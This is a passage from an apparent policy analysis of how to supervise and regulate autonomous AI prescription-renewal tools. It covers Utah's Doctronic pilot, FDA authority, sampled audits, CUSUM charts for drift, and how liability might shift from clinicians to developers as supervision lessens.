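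Some radiologists supported the idea with conditions. Scott Mahanty, who works in a large private practice, said in Rad AI's *Medical AI Is Already In Hospitals. Who Is Watching Its Safety?* that monitoring plans would need minimum contents and clear rules for handling drift. Rad AI sells radiology software.

On 1 April 2026, FDA rejected the petition, which had argued that such devices had caused few adverse events. *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026) reports FDA's reply that performance failures such as false positives aren't documented as adverse events, and that its own reviews might be one reason for the low numbers. FDA also objected that the proposal would let each manufacturer decide what was needed to control the risks.

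The petition claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a product got worse. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that FDA disagreed. When software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, for instance, a doctor may need a biopsy to learn whether the software was right.

Over several years, FDA put every application in one product category on hold, each time partly because of weaknesses in the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had a cleared product, so FDA took the holds as proof that earlier clearance doesn't guarantee good testing. Harrison.ai's reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, uses the same statistic to argue that if every application fails at first, the standards themselves should be reexamined. It also argues that delay harms patients in places with few radiologists.

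We can't tell from the holds alone whether FDA asks for too much. But they weaken the case for the petition, which would have let a company use its record with one product in place of evidence about the next. Under evidence-graded oversight, only a tool's own record at a defined task counts.

### Do companies gain by reporting less?

A staged scheme can make under-reporting worse, because a company with fewer recorded harms qualifies for lighter supervision. The company can keep its count low without lying, by defining near misses narrowly, making the complaint form hard to find, or never asking patients how they fared.

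Companies that look for problems with their products appear worse than those that don't. Hardian Health notes that the makers of HeartFlow and RayStation, two of the stand-alone products with the most reports, investigate their own cases and report what they find. Babic and colleagues also warn against treating a high number of reports as a sign of a bad product.

The best remedy for under-reporting is to base supervision on the error rate that auditors find, so that a company loses nothing by reporting more. Auditors can test how complete its reports are. If they find 12 serious errors and the company had already reported three of those, it is probably reporting about a quarter of its serious errors. The regulator could require companies to report a minimum share, and return the tool to closer review if reports are late or missing. It could also promise not to penalise a company for a near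 miss that it reports promptly, while penalising concealment heavily.

Other remedies make reporting less dependent on goodwill. Babic and colleagues suggest quarterly updates on how a device performs and where clinicians use it. Hardian Health wants a button inside the software that sends a report in one click. ECRI, the organisation behind the safety survey, accepts confidential reports about AI, investigates them and warns makers and regulators. A nurse who fears annoying her employer might report a problem to ECRI when she wouldn't contact FDA.

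### An audit, step by step

Nicholson Price, the law professor who doubts that individual clinicians can police AI, wants experts to spot-check products or audit random samples after release, as The Regulatory Review reports. For the renewal tool, a monthly audit could work like this:

1. An auditor whom the regulator has chosen compares the tool's log with the pharmacies' records, to make sure that no cases are missing. The auditor, not the maker, then draws 300 of the 6,000 requests at random. Another 50 come from complaints and high-risk drugs, but they don't count towards the overall error rate because they are likely to be worse than average.
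2. Staff remove the tool's decision and anything that would reveal it. Two clinicians with no ties to the maker or the network separately decide what they would have done. They see the patient's conversation with the tool and also the health record, which may contain facts the tool lacked.
3. The auditor compares the three decisions. Where they differ, a third clinician sees them in the same format, without knowing which is the tool's, and judges which were acceptable and how much harm each could do.
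4. The auditor checks hospital and pharmacy records for all 350 patients three months later. This can expose a mistake that the tool and both clinicians made together.
5. The regulator publishes the number of files, the errors by severity with confidence bounds, the results by patient group and software version, and what the maker has changed. It also publishes how often the two clinicians disagreed.

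Ren and colleagues used a simpler version of steps 2 and 3 to classify safety notices. Two researchers classified the notices independently, then settled their differences by discussion. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Discussion is quicker than using a third reviewer, but the more senior person's view may prevail just because of their seniority.

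If each clinician takes six minutes per file, the two would spend about 70 hours a month, compared with 300 hours for reviewing every request. That time is wasted unless the results reach somebody who can act on them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between correcting single outputs, monitoring a system over many cases, and enforcing the rules. A doctor who corrects one renewal usually can't retrain the tool, so the scheme has to name someone at the company that makes it who can, and an official who can require them to do so.

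### Detecting a slow decline

Babic and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the patients change, for example if the network opens a clinic near a retirement village and starts to receive more requests from people with kidney disease. In concept drift, the right answer for the same patient changes, perhaps because a new guideline requires a blood test before renewal. The network can detect many covariate shifts within days by tracking patients' ages, drugs and diagnoses. Concept drift is harder to notice because the requests look the same as before, so somebody has to check the decisions.

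Monthly error counts vary by chance, and a control chart helps separate chance from real change. One kind, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, suits slow declines because it adds up small excesses. Suppose auditors normally find errors, mostly minor, in 4% of the 300 random files, or 12 a month, and the regulator wants to know if the rate has risen to 6%, or 18 a month. Each month the auditors subtract 15 (halfway between 12 and 18) from the number of errors and add the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 10.

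| Month | Errors in 300 files | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| January | 13 | 0 |
| February | 17 | 2 |
| March | 18 | 5 |
| April | 16 | 6 |
| May | 19 | 10, alarm |

None of these months would look alarming by itself. A common alternative is to react only when one month's error count is more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means at least 23 errors. If the true error rate rose to 6%, that rule would take about seven months on average to raise an alarm, while the CUSUM chart would take about four. If the rate did not change, the CUSUM chart would give a false alarm less than once in ten years.

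The chart works for common errors but not for rare, severe ones, because too few occur for it to detect a change. It can also miss a decline that affects only a small group. The clinicians who do the audit may become stricter or more lenient over time. The auditor can check for this by mixing some of last year's files, unmarked, into each sample and comparing the new judgements with the old.

### When the software changes

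In a predetermined change control plan, a device's maker describes to FDA the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks each could bring. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again. FDA suggested in its reply to Harrison.ai that such plans could achieve some of what the company wanted from its petition. The company answered that the plans don't lower the amount of evidence required for products that look for many conditions at once.

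A plan for the renewal tool might let the maker train it to recognize new brand names, provided each version still caught every dangerous combination in a fixed set of test conversations. The plan could not make an assistive tool autonomous, and it does not determine how closely clinicians should watch the new version.

Sending every new version back to full review is safe, but it may lead makers to put off useful repairs. Carrying the whole record over to the new version assumes that it behaves like the old one. TruDi, a navigation device for sinus surgery, gives reason to doubt that assumption. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about the device in roughly three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. The reports can't establish that AI was the cause, nobody has published how many operations used the device in each period, and its current owner denies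 any link. Even so, the device's earlier record was a poor guide to the number of reports that followed.

A better rule is to carry over only the part of the record that still applies. Suppose the old version handled 3,000 cases without a harmful error, so its highest plausible error rate is 0.1%. The maker runs the new version on the same files, and it decides differently in 60 of them, or 2%. Experts examine all 60 and find no harmful decision, so by the rule of three, at most about 5% of changed decisions are harmful. The change therefore adds at most

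0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%

and the new version's highest plausible error rate is about 0.2%. Starting afresh, the network would need 1,500 clean cases to reach the same figure. If the new version had changed 30% of the decisions, little of the old record would still apply, and it should return to an earlier stage. Like any replay of stored cases, this method doesn't work for updates that change the questions the tool asks.

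### What should bring closer supervision back

Four kinds of event could justify reversion, and they call for different responses:

| Trigger | What it may mean | First response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury | Bad luck, or a fault that will recur | Pre-release review of similar cases | Investigators find the cause and test the repair |
| Failed audit or chart alarm | The tool has probably got worse | One stage back for all cases, or for the group with the errors | A new sample meets the gate |
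| Changed model | Part of the old record no longer applies | Closer review, depending on how many decisions changed | Enough evidence about the new version |
| New population | Nobody knows how well the tool works for these patients | Closer review for the new patients only | The tool passes the gate for that group |

A large service will have some serious injuries even if its tool is good enough, although such injuries seem the most obvious trigger for closer supervision. Suppose the regulator accepts one serious injury in 10,000 renewals. At 4,800 renewals a month, a tool that exactly met this standard would cause about one every two months. If each injury returned the whole tool to full review for three months, it would be under full review more than half the time.

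In a pilot with 250 patients, by contrast, the same tool would have only about a 2.5% chance of causing a serious injury. An injury in a pilot that small is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, which supports Utah's rule of returning its newer pilots to full review after any severe injury. A larger service should also respond at once, but only in cases like the one that went wrong, until investigators know whether the fault could recur.

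Limiting closer supervision to the affected requests also makes it practical, because the network may no longer have the staff to review every request. If 20 of the 200 daily requests involve lisinopril or spironolactone, reviewing only those takes one hour instead of ten. If a failed audit affects all cases, the network might have to accept fewer requests.

All four triggers depend on somebody noticing a problem. Lee and colleagues suggest that FDA could also issue clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Permission for lighter review could likewise expire after, say, a year, and the tool would go back a stage unless recent audits supported an extension. The company would then have to show that its tool was still safe, even if nobody had shown it to be unsafe.

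## Who should set the level of supervision, and who answers for harm?

An expiry date on lighter review works only if somebody has the power to enforce it. Utah gave that power to its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's commerce department. Perrone reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the Doctronic programme. The state's medical board may advise but can't stop a pilot. Other states and countries could give the job to different bodies, and they would also have to decide who pays when a tool injures someone.

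### Five bodies that could decide

| Body | Legal power | Expertise | Access to data | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Can keep a device off the market or limit its use | Testing devices | Makers' studies and patchy incident reports | Companies it regulates pay it fees |
| State medical boards | License and discipline people, not software | Clinical practice | Complaints, and whatever the state shares | Members' own work competes with the tool |
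| European notified bodies | Can refuse the certificate a maker needs | Technical files and quality systems | Makers' documents and inspections | The maker chooses and pays its assessor |
| Hospital accreditors | Can refuse to accredit a hospital, but have no power over a product | How hospitals run | The hospital's own records | Hospitals pay them |
| Proposed federal office | Would certify tools, and states would have to accept the result | Would have to recruit it | Could demand reports from developers | Developers' fees would fund it |

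The FDA has the strongest power of any existing American body, because a company that sells an unauthorised device breaks federal law. It can limit the uses for which a company sells a renewal tool, but it can't easily make a clinic keep enough doctors to take the work back after a failed audit.

Medical boards know more than commerce departments about how a bad refill can harm a patient. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs Utah's board, told Perrone that patients' circumstances often change within six months, and that the blood thinners on Doctronic's list become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Drug Prescribing* (2026) that medical boards should make these decisions instead of commerce departments.

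Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, whose model bill would license AI services, answers that the opposition comes mainly from doctors' economic fears. Doctors may well lose work, but patients' records could show whether Smith is right about ulcers, whatever his motives. The institute's founder also co-founded Palantir, an AI software company, so both sides have a stake in the outcome.

In their Utah Division of Professional Licensing letter, Utah's officials told the board that the state has no financial interest in any company's success. But they have a different conflict of interest, because the AI office chose the pilot, negotiated its terms and now judges how well it is going. Most officials would rather not report that their own project failed. The outside evaluators the state brought in this autumn should help.

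The proposed federal office, which Congress has not created, would be the only body designed for this job. Alon Bergman, who helped propose it, told Penn LDI that the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, should be among the bodies that help set its benchmarks. The plan leaves supervision rules to the states, which makes sense because those rules depend on local conditions, such as the number of doctors on duty in a rural clinic, whereas a tool's error rate is a national question.

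### What hospitals can get certified for

In June 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit, announced a partnership on AI standards, which they intended to reach more than 80% of American healthcare organisations (Joint Commission, 2025). The two published guidance that September, and in 2026 the Joint Commission launched a certificate called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. That July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certificate.

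The certificate is voluntary. It covers governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. CHAI's playbooks explain how to meet the standards. The Joint Commission does not certify individual products or, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, judge which uses of AI are appropriate. If the invented clinic network applied, assessors would check that somebody monitors the renewal tool, but they wouldn't decide whether a 5% audit is enough or whether the tool should be renewing blood thinners at all.

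The certificate could still be useful in a staged scheme. A regulator could allow lighter supervision only at certified sites, because even a tool with a good record is safe only where staff can notice trouble and take over. The main difficulty is cost. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary on the 2025 guidance, predicts that hospitals will need substantial new investment, even though they can build on their existing safety systems. Rural clinics are probably the least able to afford this, although they have the most to gain from an autonomous tool.

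CHAI also represents vendors, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Joint Commission, CHAI Publish Guidance on AI Development*, so companies have a say in the standards that hospitals apply to their products. And a hospital's certificate does not protect someone who renews a prescription through Doctronic at home.

### What a state can't waive

Utah can suspend its own licensing rules but not federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, and two co-authors raised this problem in the New England Journal of Medicine. In *Paper*, a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign news release about the article, Gerke asks whether the tool is a medical device and whether the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets an AI prescribe drugs at all.

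If the tool is a device, Doctronic would typically have needed FDA's authorisation before starting even a pilot. The company's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had asked FDA for permission. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) concludes that the tool meets the definition of a device in FDA's own guidance. Bressman's argument is better, at least for the later phases. The exemption for decision support covers software that helps a professional decide, and in those phases no professional decides before the pharmacy receives the prescription.

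The question about prescribing depends on the statute's requirement that a "practitioner licensed by law" authorise a refill. Gerke reads this as a licensed human. A drug dispensed without such a person's prescription is legally "misbranded", and selling it is a crime. Worst Pills, Best Pills treats Utah's waiver as the reason the pilot is exempt from this rule, but Gerke doubts that a state's waiver can do that.

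Utah's defenders could reply that "licensed by law" leaves each state to choose whom it licenses. That reply is weaker because Utah did not license the AI. It only agreed not to enforce certain rules, and the agreement published by the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) expressly states that it does not endorse or approve the company's AI. The state could also point to the physician whose name appears on every prescription, but that argument becomes doubtful once the physician no longer reads each case and nobody else does.

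Nolla's acne pilot raises the same issues. In ASCO AI in Oncology, Gerke asked whether the pilot's tool is a medical device, whether the FDA had authorised it before the pilot began, and whether only a human may write the prescriptions.

FDA could answer much of this but has avoided doing so. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's analysis, reports that early in 2026 FDA declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot and called the issue outside its remit. In July its spokesperson told Perrone that it encourages innovation while keeping safety central. Yet its August discussion paper used an antibiotic prescription for strep throat as an example, which is hard to reconcile with the view that prescribing software is outside its remit. Gerke thinks the pilot might be breaking a law that FDA has not enforced. If so, the companies depend on FDA continuing not to enforce it, which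 a later administration could change.

Congress could remove the doubt about prescribing by passing the Healthy Technology Act, which would let an FDA-authorised AI prescribe in states that allow it. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and the House referred it to its Energy and Commerce Committee the same day. LegisLetter's *H.R. 238*, a bill-tracking page updated in April 2026, lists no later action and no cosponsors. Unless it passes first, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

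Bressman takes the bill as a sign that the law is unsettled at best, and Gerke describes it as a change to the present rule. But according to the official title in U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), the bill's purpose is to "clarify" that AI can qualify, so a supporter could argue that the law already allows it. The bill is weak evidence either way because it has no cosponsors.

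The White House has also added some uncertainty. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes a December 2025 executive order that tells federal agencies to look for state AI rules that obstruct national policy. The government might then sue or use federal funding as leverage. States that restrict medical AI probably have more to fear from this than Utah, whose pilot fits the order's aims. The order can't override state law by itself because, as Bergman points out, only Congress has that power.

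### If liability followed supervision

When a tool injures someone, a court has to decide who pays. It could reasonably hold responsible whoever could have stopped the error. Responsibility would then shift towards the developer as supervision decreases, much as the 2025 licensing proposal suggests.

| Supervision | Who could have stopped the error | Who would mainly answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review | The clinician, if the clinic allowed enough time | Clinician and clinic |
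| Retrospective review | The developer before the first dose, the clinician afterwards | Developer, and the clinician for harm that a competent review would have prevented |
| Sampled audit | The developer, except in the sampled cases | Developer, and the clinic if it ignored a pattern |
| Escalation only | The developer, until a case reaches a clinician | Developer, and the clinician for escalated cases |

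Under the American learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker that has properly warned the doctor doesn't have to warn the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can pass the warning on. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that the doctrine may also protect an AI developer while a physician stands between the software and the patient. The developer loses that protection when the AI advises patients directly. Etkin and Joralemon set aside automated renewals like Utah's as a separate problem.

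Nobody knows yet what takes the doctrine's place. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a federal court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can count as a product, which would make its developer liable for a defective design. The company's terms of service did not prevent this. But the case did not concern medical software, and it settled in January 2026 before an appeals court could review the ruling.

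*Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* cites a legal analysis which found that courts still hold clinicians to the existing standard of care, and that relying on an AI's recommendation gives them only limited protection from liability. Etkin and Joralemon note that clinicians may eventually also be held liable for not using AI, if courts decide that a careful doctor would have consulted it.

These rules give a developer a reason to keep a doctor reviewing its tool's output even when the doctor adds little. A company whose tool has passed its gate would lose some legal protection by giving up pre-release review. It might prefer to keep a physician who approves 200 files a day, catches few errors and is held liable for the rest. Legislators could counter this by making the developer share liability when tests with planted errors have shown that reviewers miss too many.

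### A doctor's name on an unread prescription

Suppose the renewal tool has reached the sampled-audit stage, and each prescription carries a physician's name. The man who takes lisinopril and spironolactone ends up in hospital, and the physician named on his prescription never saw his file.

If liability followed supervision, the developer would pay, but it is unclear who is liable under present law. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) explains that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any problems. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello said the courts haven't worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

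The physician could argue that she had no chance to catch the mistake. The man's lawyer could reply that putting her name on thousands of prescriptions she would never read was itself careless. Utah's promise not to discipline her doesn't bind a patient who sues. Given the wording of the agreement, she also couldn't claim that the state had vouched for the tool.

The man might do no better against the company. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm its products cause. The ruling in Garcia suggests that such terms won't always hold, but he would have to go to court to find out whether these do. Public Citizen (2026), the consumer group behind Worst Pills, Best Pills, complained to Utah that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent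 accountability. The complaint is fair as long as Doctronic's terms stand.

The state could settle this in its agreement by requiring the developer to accept liability for every decision that no clinician approved, and to cover the named physician's costs if a patient sues. The physician would still answer for her own work, including the files she audits and the cases the tool escalates to her. The prescribers whom LaRocco and colleagues surveyed also tended to place more responsibility on organisations than on individuals. The man shouldn't have to find out which phase the tool was in before claiming. He could claim from the company's insurer, which could then recover a share from the clinic if one of its reviewers had been careless.

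### Who has the money to pay

Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Sheppard Mullin thinks this coverage may influence how courts and regulators later assign responsibility. It also partly answers Public Citizen's objection, since a patient who won a claim could collect from the insurer.

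Insurers could also push companies to produce evidence. Doctronic was charging $4 per renewal. If one renewal in 100,000 led to a successful claim and the average payment were $500,000 (both figures are invented), claims alone would cost $5 per renewal, more than the fee. So an insurer has good reason to ask about rare harms, and it could lower the premium as the tool's record grows. But it has the same statistical problem as a regulator. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a successful claim, so the early premiums are partly guesswork.

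Insurers may also withdraw cover. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) discusses exclusions for generative AI that date from January 2026 and can leave a company with only its own capital to pay claims. A small start-up risks little by promising to accept all liability, because it can't pay more than it has. If a company loses its cover, its tool should therefore return to pre-release review, as it would after a failed audit.

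Legislators sometimes use protection from liability as a reward. *Governing AI for Mental Health* describes a Utah law on mental health chatbots that gives companies a legal defence if they adopt certain safety measures. To qualify, a company has to describe how licensed professionals took part in developing its product, but the law doesn't define meaningful involvement, so very little involvement is enough. If a state offered makers of prescribing tools a similar defence, the defence should depend on what independent auditors find.

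The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive because claims involving AI are difficult to prove. It withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer finds no proposed successor. The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It requires companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

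That should help a patient injured by an autonomous tool. It will help less if the patient complains that a hospital supervised the tool badly, because that claim is about the hospital's conduct, not a defective product. Such claims still depend on each country's negligence rules.

### One national standard or many local trials

Bressman uses the history of medicine to argue for a national standard. In the nineteenth century, American medical training varied widely, and the Flexner Report of 1910 exposed how poor many schools were. States still license doctors, but they all use much the same requirements, which national bodies oversee. Bressman sees Utah's programme as a return to the earlier disorder, with companies choosing their own benchmarks and promising to study performance after launch.

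The disorder in state rules is likely to spread. Penn LDI counts more than 250 state bills that affect AI. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, while legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. A company can start in the state with the least strict rules, and its program will make the same mistakes in every state it enters. The AMA, the main association of American doctors, has also called for risk-based oversight by the FDA.

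The best reply to calls for a national standard is that nobody yet knows what it should be. Any number that Congress or FDA chose today would rest on very little evidence, and a mistake would affect the whole country. Utah has already corrected several mistakes, for example by dropping a heart-rhythm drug from Doctronic's list and giving its later pilots stricter gates. Waiting for Washington also hurts people who can't get a prescription renewed, and FDA took years to follow its 2019 paper on AI devices with key guidance. Mello, who has plenty of criticisms of the pilot, thinks it "deserves thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand".

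Local trials deserve that defence only if others can learn from them. Bressman told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Its pilots still don't measure the same thing, because Doctronic and Nolla treat disagreement between two physicians differently. Some states also haven't settled who is in charge. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) names Arizona, Delaware and Texas as places where a dispute like the one between Utah's medical board and its AI office could arise.

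Medical AI would still need local testing under a national standard. Bergman criticises a 2026 executive order on powerful AI models for reviewing the model itself, when the danger to patients depends on how and where a clinic uses it. He wants hospitals to measure results on their own patients even if a tool is certified.

States could do a good deal without Congress. Bressman suggests that they align their standards as they build their sandboxes, and they could sensibly start by agreeing on what counts as a harmful error and who judges it. Suppose five states each supervised 600 renewals by the same version of a tool and found no harmful errors. Each state alone could rule out a harmful error rate above 0.5%. If their definitions matched and their patients were similar, they could pool the 3,000 cases and rule out a rate above 0.1%.
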